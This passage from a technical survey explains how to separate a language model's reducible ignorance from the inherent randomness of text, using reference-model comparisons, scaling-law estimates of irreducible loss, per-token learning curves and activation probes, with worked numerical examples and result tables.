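$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\Delta(y)] = \big[H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big]-\big[H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)$$

The expected loss difference is therefore the target's excess risk minus the reference's. The reference's excess risk is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the difference can't exceed the target's excess risk. This still holds after averaging over contexts. The proof doesn't require a good reference, but a bad one gives a low difference, or a negative one if it predicts worse than the target.

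Suppose the true distribution over two tokens is 90/10, the target outputs 50/50 and the reference 70/30.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Target's excess risk, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | 0.531 |
| Reference's excess risk, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,r)$ | 0.168 |
| Expected loss difference | 0.363 |
| KL from reference to target, $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\Vert\,q)$ | 0.119 |
| Reference entropy, $H(r)$ | 0.881 |

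The target's loss is 1 bit on either token. The reference's loss is 0.515 bits on the common token and 1.737 bits on the rare one, so the loss difference is either +0.485 or −0.737 bits. In real text, these differences occur in the proportions 90/10, for an average of 0.363 bits. The KL divergence averages them in the reference's own proportions, 70/30, which gives only 0.119 bits. The divergence is less than a quarter of the target's excess risk because the reference is itself too unsure.

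A reference can also be overconfident. If the true distribution is 50/50, a target that outputs 50/50 has no excess risk. Against a reference that outputs 80/20, the KL divergence is 0.278 bits. Both this divergence and the reference's lower entropy wrongly suggest that the target is missing knowledge. The expected loss difference is −0.322 bits, which correctly shows that the reference is the worse predictor.

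Calibration removes some of the average error from using the reference model in place of the true distribution. Suppose the reference outputs 70/30 in two equally common contexts whose true distributions are 90/10 and 50/50, while the target outputs 50/50 in both. The KL divergence is 0.119 bits in each context. The expected loss differences are 0.363 and −0.126 bits, which also average 0.119 because the tokens in the two contexts taken together follow 70/30. In general, the averages agree if, for each pair $q$ and $r$, the next tokens follow $r$ across all the contexts where the target outputs $q$ and the reference outputs $r$. This condition is stricter than ordinary calibration because it also requires that the target's prediction add no information about the next token beyond the reference's. Even when the condition holds, the KL divergence can be far from the expected loss difference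 in any one context, as it is in both contexts here.

The loss difference is noisy. In the main example, its standard deviation at one token is 0.367 bits, about the same as its mean, so it takes about 340 such tokens to bring the standard error down to 0.02 bits. It is therefore better suited to groups of tokens, for example to measure how much the target's loss exceeds the reference's on dates. Labeling individual tokens requires the entropy or the KL divergence, and those labels depend on trusting the reference.

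### What the comparison requires

The bound suggests using the model with the lowest average loss on a given text as the reference, whatever its size, because it gives the tightest estimate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues chose MPT-30B as the reference for small Pythia models because it had a lower loss than two other candidates on 16 passages, which they excluded from the results. For Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, they used Qwen2.5-72B. Its loss on recent web text was 0.395 nats per byte, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.334 on the same passages, so the reference's own average excess risk was at least 0.06 nats per byte.

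The two models also need matching vocabularies. Suppose one model has a single token for "Stockholm" and gives it 60%, while another splits the word into "Stock" and "holm", giving "Stock" 70% and then "holm" 90%. Comparing 60% with 70% would be wrong because "Stock" could also begin "Stockport". The second model gives the whole word 63%. Ahdritz and colleagues avoided the problem by pairing models from the same family, though they note that the method doesn't require this.

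For models from different families, one solution is to convert both models' predictions into predictions over bytes, the units in which computers store text. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that the conversion must account for every token sequence that spells the same bytes, since a word can often be split into tokens in several ways. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) gives an exact method and warns that other ways of reconciling vocabularies may distort a model's output. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) extends exact conversion to any two vocabularies built by byte-pair encoding, the common technique of merging frequent fragments into tokens. Average losses are easier to compare, because each model's losses can be added up over a passage and divided by the passage's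 length in bytes.

The choice of measure can be limited by which probabilities are available. Reference entropy requires the reference model's whole distribution, and the KL divergence requires both models' whole distributions. The loss difference requires only the probability each model assigned to the token that came next. None of the three can be computed from a service that returns text without probabilities.

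The reference should be a base model, because it has to approximate the distribution of human-written text, and post-training shifts a model toward the answers its developers prefer. Low entropy in a chat model may therefore reflect post-training rather than how predictable the text is. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used the base versions of Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro when measuring their losses, and left out the formatting that marks turns in a chat.

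Finally, neither model should have trained on the test text. The proof above treats $r$ as fixed before the next token is drawn from $p$. A reference that has memorized the report of a fair coin toss can give the recorded result a probability near one. The loss difference is then about 1 bit, even if the target was right to predict 50/50. Ahdritz and colleagues used Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training cutoff, because selecting by edit date would have let in older text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took web pages from an August 2026 crawl and required a date from that summer on each page, but they acknowledge that new pages can quote old text.

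### When the reference is also unsure

A reference model's prediction is more informative when it is confident than when it is uncertain. If the reference correctly gives nearly all its probability to one token, the true distribution has almost no entropy there, and nearly all of the target's expected loss is excess risk. An uncertain prediction could mean that the true distribution is spread over several tokens, that both models lack a relevant fact, or both. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore describe tokens where the reference is uncertain as a catch-all class and call them "aleatoric-like".

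One of their examples is a biography that breaks off inside the parentheses giving a person's dates of birth and death. LLaMA 30B was unsure of the next token, so the token counts as aleatoric-like, even though a date of death is a fact. The 90/10 example would also land in this class, because the reference's entropy is 0.881 bits. More than half of the target's 1 bit of uncertainty there is excess risk, but giving each token only one label hides this. Ahdritz and colleagues accept that they ignore such mixtures. In partial defense, they suggest that one can often find a single token that determines which answer a model gives when it was unsure of the answer.

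Which tokens fall into the catch-all "aleatoric-like" class also depends on the reference model. A better-trained model moves tokens out of the class because it has learned more facts and more of the regularities that people may mistake for free variation, such as obscure idioms and archaic verb forms. The label therefore means only that this particular reference model remained uncertain about the token.

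Ahdritz and colleagues tried to get labels without a reference by writing prompts from Wikidata, a database of facts. The question of which country Stockholm is in has one answer, while a request for something found in Sweden has many, so the type of uncertainty should be known in advance. They could not produce a diverse enough set of prompts, and the models often did not respond to the prompts as intended.

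### The same model with an ideal prompt

A stand-in need not be a larger model. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, use the target itself, given the best possible prompt. They study questions that a model must answer from a supplied document, and they too define epistemic uncertainty as the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. Their ideal prompt $s^*$ is the one sequence of tokens that, placed before every input $x$, brings the model closest to the true distribution on average:

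$$s^* = \arg\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s,x)\big)\big]$$

Nobody can find this prompt, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Bakman and colleagues instead derive an upper limit on the divergence between the prompted and unprompted model. The two share all their weights and differ only in their internal activations. Let $h^*$ and $h$ be the final activations with and without the ideal prompt, and $W$ the matrix that converts activations into a score for each token. Then

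$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid s^*,x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big) \le 2\,\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$$

The factor of 2 arises because the prompt changes both the token scores and the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each change contributes at most $\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$.

Since $h^*$ is unknown too, they assume that the gap lies mostly along three directions in the activations, which they associate with relying on the document, understanding it and being honest. They find each direction by contrasting activations under different prompts, such as instructions to be honest and to lie, and fit three weights to 256 answers marked right or wrong. The score often detects errors well. They grade it by how much accuracy improves when the least certain answers are discarded, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions that combine several Wikipedia passages, it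 scored 66.6, compared with 53.5 for the best competing method. But for a Mistral model on questions about long stories, it scored 38.5, while the best competitor scored 55.5.

These results support the score as an error detector more than they support using an ideally prompted model in place of the true distribution. Nobody ran the ideally prompted model, and the score's weights came from marked answers. There may also be no prompt that brings a given model close to the true distribution. Bakman and colleagues cite a proof that for any computable function, some transformer (the standard language-model design) and some prompt compute it, but that transformer need not be the model being tested. If neither the model's weights nor the prompt cont,ains the country where Vänern lies, the ideally prompted model will be as unsure as the original, and comparing the two will miss ignorance that a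 larger model could expose. The problem is smaller in the setting they chose, where the document usually supplies the missing fact.

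## Estimating the loss that no model can remove

The average loss difference between a target and a reference model can't exceed the target's excess risk, but it can be much smaller. Estimating how much smaller requires knowing the irreducible loss. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers record the losses of models of many sizes and extrapolate to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model.

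### The constant in a scaling law

The extrapolation relies on a scaling law. The basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the size of the model, the amount of training data or the amount of computation, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive. As $C$ grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the loss approaches the constant $L_\infty$. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in $C$ halves the distance to the constant. A model with a loss of 3 nats and a constant of 2 would improve to 2.5, then 2.25, then 2.125.

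Subtracting the constant and taking logarithms gives

$$\log(L - L_\infty) = \log A - \alpha \log C$$

so the losses fall on a straight line if both axes are logarithmic and the constant is right. If the constant is too low, the line flattens out at large sizes. If it is too high, the line plunges. Fitting a scaling law therefore means looking for the constant that leaves the straightest line.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

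$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues derived this form by splitting the loss into parts, much as is done in statistical learning theory. The term in $N$ is the approximation error from limited model capacity, and the term in $D$ is the error from limited data and unfinished training. With unlimited capacity and data, both terms would vanish and the loss would equal $E$. They therefore wrote that $E$ "should correspond to the entropy of natural text".

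This reading assumes that models of the chosen design approach the true distribution as they grow. Any error they share at every size would also end up in $E$. There are signs that this happens. According to *Fast and Simplex* (2025), recent studies have found that most changes to model design and training method shift $E$ but not the exponent. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a higher $E$ for diffusion models, which refine many tokens together, than for models that generate one token at a time. The entropy of a text doesn't depend on the model, so if $E$ changes with the model's design while the text stays the same, at least one of the fitted values includes some excess risk.

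The reading also assumes that the power law continues far beyond the largest model anyone has trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that slopes can differ between ranges of scale and calls the law a local empirical model. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a bend in their own data, so projections from small models differed from projections from large ones, and they left it for future work.

### From Shannon to Chinchilla

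Estimates of the entropy of text are older than language models. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess English text letter by letter and concluded that each letter carries about 1 bit of information. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) notes that an alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry up to 4.8 bits per character.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws with no constant at all. Their law for model size was

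$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

in nats per token, so doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Extended forever, this would bring the loss to zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off in their data, but they pointed out that it had to come eventually because language has entropy.

Kaplan and colleagues also guessed where the loss might level off. Their law for computation predicted that loss would fall faster than their law for data allowed, given how slowly they thought the training data should grow. The two laws crossed at about $10^{12}$ parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They conjectured that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the entropy of text. They described the numbers behind the crossing as uncertain by an order of magnitude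 in either direction.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and obtained $E = 1.69$. Loss per token depends on the text and on how the vocabulary divides it, and the two teams used different text, so the agreement with 1.7 is weak evidence for either estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues also concluded that training data should grow much faster than Kaplan and colleagues had thought, which removes the reason to expect the crossing.

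Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart by reading the position and color of each point. Their refit raised the estimate of $E$ from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit because it averaged the errors over training runs instead of adding them up, as Hoffmann's team confirmed.

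The correction matters more for excess risk than for loss. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built on their findings, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting these numbers into both formulas gives:

| Fit | Constant | Excess risk | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.227 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.157 | 1.974 |

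All values are in nats per token, and the last digits are rounded. The predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but the second estimate of Chinchilla's excess risk is 31% lower than the first. A good model's excess risk is the small amount left after subtracting a large constant from its loss, so a modest error in the constant changes the excess risk a lot.

### An estimate for web text from August 2026

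Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made a newer estimate from 96 passages in their sample of recent web pages. Their best-fitting constant was 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334.

The fit used 28 average losses, each from two or more models of about the same size, across five families of public models. All five families shared one irreducible loss because their models were given the same passages. Each family had its own power law for the decline in excess risk with model size, plus a smaller power-law term for disagreement among similar models, which was measured separately and held fixed. This left 11 numbers to fit: the shared irreducible loss, and a scale and an exponent for each family.

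To see how firmly the data determined the constant, they used a method called profiling:

1. Choose a candidate value for the constant and hold it fixed.
2. Refit the other ten numbers, so that each family's curve can adapt to the candidate as well as possible.
3. Record the remaining squared error.
4. Repeat for other candidates, and keep those whose error is no more than about 26% above the lowest error found.

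The 26% comes from a standard statistical test at the 95% level, given 28 data points and 11 fitted numbers. The candidates that passed ranged from 0.260 to 0.352. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then used a measured loss to lower the top of the range, since no model's expected loss can be below the irreducible loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss on these passages of any model they tested, 0.3337, followed by Kimi-K2-Base at 0.3402.

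They treat the result as a sensitivity range rather than a 95% confidence interval, because the test's assumptions about the errors may not hold, and the range doesn't account for the choice of passages or variation between training runs. The cap also assumes that DeepSeek's model had not memorized any of the text.

The constant is hard to determine because a change in it can be almost entirely offset by a change in the exponent. In Pythia, one of the five families, the models with 70 million and 405 million parameters had average losses of 0.755 and 0.588. A power law can pass exactly through both points with a constant of either 0.260 or 0.334. At 162 million parameters, the first curve predicts a loss of 0.667 and the second 0.665. The constants differ by 0.074 but the predictions differ by only 0.002, and both predictions miss the measured loss of 0.658 by several times that much. Clearly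 distinguishing the curves would require models with losses much closer to the floor.

For the same reason, an accurate forecast of a model's loss is weak evidence about the constant. The page for one of the Delphi models, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, describes a forecast, registered in advance, that came within 0.2% of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and used 300 times less computation than training that model. A forecast can be this accurate even if its estimate of the constant is wrong, because only the sum of the constant and the excess risk has to be right.

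The form of the law is also uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared a single power law for the whole excess risk with a sum of two power laws, and neither consistently predicted losses better. Their law also has no separate term for training data. The Pythia models all trained on 300 billion tokens, so any loss from limited data could be similar at every model size and hard to tell apart from the constant.

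An extrapolated floor can also be too high. In a side analysis on C4, a collection of web text from 2019, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used an earlier estimate of the floor, 0.437 nats per byte. Two models had losses below it on C4, DeepSeek-V3-Base at 0.430 and GLM-4.5-Base at 0.417. Either the estimate was too high or the models had seen some of the text in training, and we can't determine which from the losses alone.

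In Shannon's units, 0.317 nats is 0.46 bits per byte, less than half of his 1 bit per letter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base already achieves 0.48. The comparison is loose, since the texts differ and the models had up to 1,024 tokens of context. More context can only lower the irreducible loss, so the estimate applies to predictions made with about that much. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) points out that a compression program starts with no knowledge and learns as it reads, while a language model has learned in advance, which is closer to what people usually mean by the entropy of English.

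### How much excess risk a reference recovers

With an estimate of the irreducible loss $E$, we can calculate the share of a target's excess risk that the loss difference recovers:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{reference}}}{L_{\text{target}} - E}$$

The Pythia model with 405 million parameters has a loss of 0.588 nats per byte, so its excess risk is 0.271 if the floor is 0.317, the central estimate. Qwen2.5-72B has a loss of 0.395, which is lower by 0.193, or 71% of Pythia's excess risk. If the floor is 0.260, Pythia's excess risk is 0.328 and the same difference is only 59% of it. The table gives results for other pairs, calculated from the losses that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured.

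| Target | Reference | Loss difference | Floor 0.260 | Floor 0.317 | Floor 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 405M | Pythia 6.9B | 0.096 | 29% | 35% | 38% |
| Pythia 405M | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.193 | 59% | 71% | 76% |
| Pythia 405M | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.254 | 78% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.061 | 46% | 79% | 100% |

The two entries of 100% are true by construction, because the highest floor is DeepSeek's own loss.

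For a small target, the best available reference recovers most of the excess risk even at the lowest floor. A reference from the same family can recover much less. The larger Pythia model recovers only about a third, although it has 17 times as many parameters as the target (it also comes from an older release, trained on data with duplicate documents removed). Pairing models from one family, as Ahdritz and colleagues did with LLaMA, may therefore cause much of the target's reducible uncertainty to be mistaken for real variety in the text.

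The calculation becomes less informative as the target improves. The uncertainty in the floor, 0.074 nats, is about a quarter of Pythia's excess risk at the central floor, but nearly as large as Qwen2.5-72B's excess risk of 0.078 nats. If the target is as good as the best reference, the comparison recovers none of its excess risk, whatever the floor.

These shares are averages over text and don't measure the proportion of tokens that a comparison would label correctly. Suppose that in a passage of 100 tokens the target has 6 nats of excess risk on one person's name and 0.1 nats on each of 40 other tokens, for a total of 10. A reference with no excess risk on the name, but no better than the target elsewhere, recovers 60% of the total while revealing excess risk at only one of the 41 tokens that have it.

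### Tokens that stop improving

Estimating the irreducible loss for each token separately would be useful. One could measure the loss on a token with larger and larger models until it stops falling, and call the remaining loss irreducible.

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tracked individual tokens during the training of OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters that share a vocabulary and training data. For each token in a set of held-out texts, they recorded the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) at successive points in training and fitted a straight line to see whether it was rising or falling. They called a token stagnated if its perplexity had no significant trend and the first and last values were within 5% of the average. About 40% of tokens fluctuated too much to fit any category.

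Tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first tenth of training also stagnated in the larger models, but tokens that had stagnated in the 175-billion-parameter model were often still improving in the smaller ones. More tokens therefore seem to stagnate as models grow. Stagnation also persisted across a more than hundredfold increase in size, which is the best evidence that a flat loss means there is nothing left to learn.

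But most of the stagnated tokens were prepositions, determiners and punctuation marks, and Xia and colleagues label them "already learned". Many could simply be easy to predict. A token counts as stagnated if its perplexity is flat, whether it is a comma that every model predicts with 99% probability or the result of a coin toss that every model predicts with 50%. Xia and colleagues don't separately examine the hard cases, which are tokens whose loss is both flat and high.

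Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, give a strong reason to doubt that such tokens are irreducible. They trained models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs and recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation set. The loss on a typical token stayed on a high plateau, dropped over a short interval, and then stayed on a lower plateau. They described this with an S-shaped curve:

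$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))\big]$$

Here $a$ is the amount of training, the amount of data or the model size, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The token's loss falls by $\Delta_i$ around the point $\tau_i$, called its learning time, and $\lambda_i$ determines how sudden the drop is. Some tokens' loss had not dropped by the end, and these tokens counted as "unlearned".

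A token that models have not yet learned has a flat, high loss, just like a token whose loss is irreducible. Suppose every model up to 6 billion parameters gives the next token a probability of one eighth in two contexts. Eight words fit equally well in the first context, while the next token in the second is part of a surname that only a much larger model would have learned. The loss is 3 bits in both cases at every size tested, so we cannot tell from the curves which one will drop later. Repeating the training does not help either, because a token that one run has not yet learned will probably look unlearned in the others. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time in three runs with different random seeds.

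Learning times also had a long tail. Many tokens dropped early and progressively fewer dropped later, roughly following a power law, and Wang and colleagues could reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve from this distribution alone. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) had proposed a theory of this kind, in which a model learns discrete skills in order of how often they are useful. In the simplest version, a token's loss is $b$ until the model learns the skill it depends on and $a$ afterward. If a fraction $p_k$ of tokens depends on skill $k$, the average loss after $n$ skills is

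$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

When $p_k$ is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the sum shrinks roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, so the loss follows a power law plus a constant. If the fit is good, the smooth curve therefore shows how much loss can still be removed, but not which tokens it comes from. On this account, every model so far has had some tokens on their upper plateau.

Even a perfect model's loss on one token depends on which token happened to come next, so it isn't the entropy at that point. If the true distribution is 90/10 and the rarer token occurs, a model's loss rises from 1 bit to 3.3 bits as its prediction improves from 50/50 to 90/10. Xia and colleagues call a rising trend "forgetting", but some rises could come from this kind of learning. They also found that for tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity in larger models first rose and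 then fell, so the direction of a trend at one size may not hold at another.

Averaging over groups of tokens removes much of this noise. If a larger model has a clearly lower average loss on a group chosen before running it, the smaller model had excess risk on that group. Equal losses don't establish that the loss is irreducible, because both models may lack the same knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens into six groups by the output entropy of one fixed model, OLMo-7B. They describe that entropy as a proxy for difficulty, not a measurement of irreducible randomness.

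## Training a probe to predict what the larger model knows

Comparing a target model with a reference means running both, and anyone able to run the reference on every token could use it in place of the target. To avoid running the reference every time, Ahdritz and colleagues ran it once over a large body of text to produce labels, then trained a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict those labels from the target's internal activations. The finished probe works without the reference and adds almost no computation, because the target has already computed the activations.

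The experiment also has some theoretical interest. No score computed from the output distribution alone can separate ignorance from real variety, but two contexts with identical output distributions may still have different activations. If a probe can use the activations to predict where a larger model would be confident, then the target model's activations contain information about its ignorance that is missing from its output entropy.

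### From Wikipedia articles to labeled tokens

The main training text was a set of 71,586 new Wikipedia articles, about 18.5 million tokens in all. The researchers set aside 2,900 articles for validation and another 2,900 for testing. They prepared the tokens in four steps:

1. Run both models on every article and record each model's output entropy at every token.
2. Keep only the tokens at which the target's entropy falls in one band, by default 2 to 3 bits.
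3. Label a token positive if the reference's entropy is below 0.2 bits, and negative if it is within 0.1 bits of the target's. Discard all other tokens.
4. Group the remaining tokens by the token that comes immediately before them. Within each group, randomly discard examples of the more common class until the two classes are about equal.

Suppose the target's entropy at some token is 2.4 bits. If the reference's entropy is 0.1 bits, the token is labeled positive, and the target's uncertainty counts as epistemic. If the reference's entropy is 2.35 bits, the token is labeled negative, or "aleatoric-like". If it is 1.3 bits, the token is left out.

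The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so on unfiltered text a probe could score well by working out the target's entropy and predicting a similar value for the reference. That would be useless, since anyone running the target can already see its entropy. The entropy band prevents this because the correlation is negligible within a band one bit wide. The band needs an upper limit as well as a lower one because the reference is rarely confident where the target's entropy is very high.

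The third step leaves a gap between the classes, which makes the task easier. Uncertainty at a token where the reference's entropy is 1.3 bits may combine ignorance and real variety, so either label would be partly wrong. Leaving such tokens out was a way to test whether the activations contain any usable information at all.

The balancing in the fourth step removes another shortcut. Almost any word can start a sentence, so both models tend to have high entropy after a period, and a probe could learn to answer "negative" whenever the preceding token is a period. The procedure therefore balances the two classes for each preceding token, so that this token alone is almost useless for predicting the label. If 300 positive and 900 negative tokens follow "the", it discards each negative with probability $1 - 300/900 = 2/3$, which leaves about 300 of each. If a preceding token occurs with only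 one class, it discards all of that token's examples.

The tokens that survive are a small fraction of those where the two models differ. For each one, the probe receives $h$, the activations at one layer of the target, taken at the position from which the target predicts the next token. A linear probe computes

$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the target itself stays frozen. A linear probe can use only information that lies along a single direction in the activations. The researchers also trained probes with one hidden layer of 2,048 units, which can combine features in more complicated ways. Both kinds make their prediction before the next token exists, so they assess a position in the text and not a particular word.

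### Results and baselines

All the models in these experiments date from 2023. The table gives the AUC on the held-out Wikipedia articles for probes that read a middle layer of the target.

| Target / reference | Linear probe | Probe with hidden layer | Entropy threshold | Entropy threshold after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA 7B / 65B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
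| Pythia 1.4B / 12B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The entropy threshold is the best classifier that uses only the target's output entropy. Its scores are close to 0.5, the score for random guessing, which confirms that the band removed most of the correlation.

The fine-tuned version tests how much the probe might gain simply from adapting to the new articles, which differ a little from the text the target trained on. Ahdritz and colleagues trained the target's last layer to imitate the reference's predictions on the same articles, then applied the best threshold to the new entropy. The linear probe still led by about 0.3 for LLaMA but by only 0.12 for Pythia, so adaptation could account for more of the Pythia result.

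A third baseline replaced the activations with the target's initial embedding of the preceding token, which is the list of numbers that represents the token before the first layer processes it. Its AUC was 0.54 for LLaMA 7B and 65B. The balancing step guarantees a score near 0.5, so this result confirms that the balancing worked. It doesn't measure how much a probe could learn from the preceding token in ordinary text, where the classes are unbalanced.

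Within this setup, the result is robust. Ten training runs of the nonlinear probe with different random seeds gave AUCs within 0.002 of each other. Linear probes also scored 0.91, 0.90 and 0.87 in the bands from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4 bits when the target and reference were the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor. These probes read the final layer, which usually gives somewhat lower scores. A probe on the chat version of the 7B model scored 0.90 in the middle band, so the information seems to survive post-training, which can damage calibration.

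The probes also transferred to a different reference. A linear probe trained on labels from LLaMA 30B had an AUC of 0.87 when tested on labels from LLaMA 65B, compared with 0.88 for a probe trained on the 65B labels (again from the final layer). The nonlinear probes scored 0.89 and 0.92, respectively. The probes therefore did not mainly learn the peculiarities of one reference, though the two references belong to the same family and were trained on the same data.

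A much stronger reference could raise or lower the scores, because Ahdritz and colleagues expect it to have two opposing effects. It would leave fewer knowable tokens in the negative class, and cleaner labels should be easier to predict. But more of its confidence would come from subtle patterns and memorized passages, which a probe on the target may be unable to identify. Moving from 30B to 65B made little difference, but today's best models are so far beyond LLaMA 65B that this comparison gives little guidance.

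### Other kinds of text and other layers

A probe trained on Wikipedia might rely on patterns specific to encyclopedia writing. To check, the researchers tested the trained probes, without retraining, on computer code from GitHub, multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, and question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange. They filtered and balanced these texts in the same way. The table gives the AUC of linear probes on the middle or final layer.

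| Target / reference | Layer | Wikipedia | Code | Parliament | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | middle | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | final | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA 7B / 65B | middle | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| | final | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 1.4B / 12B | middle | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| | final | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Every probe lost accuracy on the new text, but the LLaMA probes kept most of their predictive power. Stack Exchange posts, which are mostly English prose, were the easiest. The parliamentary results are the least certain, because that set was much smaller and scores varied more from probe to probe. An entropy threshold also reached 0.61 on the parliamentary text for LLaMA 7B and 30B, compared with 0.52 on code, so the probe's advantage there was smaller than its score alone would indicate. Pythia's middle-layer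 probe did poorly on code, scoring 0.67, compared with 0.55 for the threshold.

The middle layer was usually better than the final one, and for LLaMA the difference was largest on the parliamentary text. Pythia on code was a clear exception. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), which trains probes to estimate confidence in individual tokens of generated code, hypothesizes that the top layers concentrate on predicting the next token, while middle layers may be more abstract and capture local uncertainty better. This makes sense here because the final activations only have to produce the right scores for each token. They don't need to differ between two contexts with equally spread-out predictions, even if one involves a missing fact and the other a free choice of words.

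### Closer to ordinary use

The probes above aren't usable as they stand, because the filters require the reference model. A program running only the target model can find the tokens in the entropy band, but it can't exclude those where the reference model's entropy is intermediate.

Ahdritz and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes without the gap, labeling every token in the band by whether the reference's entropy was below a single cutoff, such as 1 bit. For LLaMA 7B with the 65B reference, the AUC fell to 0.80–0.85 and the accuracy to 73–77%. Entropy thresholds still scored only 0.52–0.58. Moving the cutoff to 0.5 or 0.2 bits barely changed the results.

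Much of the drop came from tokens near the cutoff, where the probe was right only about half the time. This is not very worrying, since a reference entropy of 0.95 bits means much the same as one of 1.05. When the researchers tested one of these probes only on clear cases, its AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.89.

A bigger problem is that these test sets still contain equal numbers of positive and negative tokens. In ordinary text, when the target's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits, the reference's entropy is usually in the same range and only occasionally much lower. AUC doesn't depend on class proportions, so it can stay high even when most of a probe's warnings are wrong.

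Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 75%, meaning that it flags 75% of positive tokens, and a specificity of 75%, meaning that it correctly passes over 75% of negative ones. These values are in line with the accuracy of the gapless probes. Suppose also that 5% of the tokens in the band are positive, a figure chosen for illustration. Out of 10,000 tokens:

| | Reference confident | Reference not confident |
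|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 375 | 2,375 |
| Not flagged | 125 | 7,125 |

The probe raises 2,750 flags, of which 375 are right. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is

$$\frac{0.75\times 0.05}{0.75\times 0.05 + 0.25\times 0.95} = 0.136$$

or about 14%. On a balanced test set, the same probe would have a precision of 75%. To make even half of the flags right at this sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to 96%.

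Of the paper's experiments, the regressions come closest to ordinary conditions. They predict the reference model's entropy as a number, using unbalanced Wikipedia tokens from the 2-to-3-bit band. The mean squared error was 0.29 for the nonlinear regression and 0.37 for the linear one. Guessing that the reference model's entropy equals the target's gave an error of 0.39, so the linear regression was barely better than this guess.

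The researchers also used the regressions as classifiers, flagging each token whose predicted reference entropy was below 1 bit. The nonlinear version had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.14, meaning that 70% of its flags were correct but it missed 86% of the tokens whose reference entropy was actually below 1 bit. The linear version had similar precision and a recall of 0.02.

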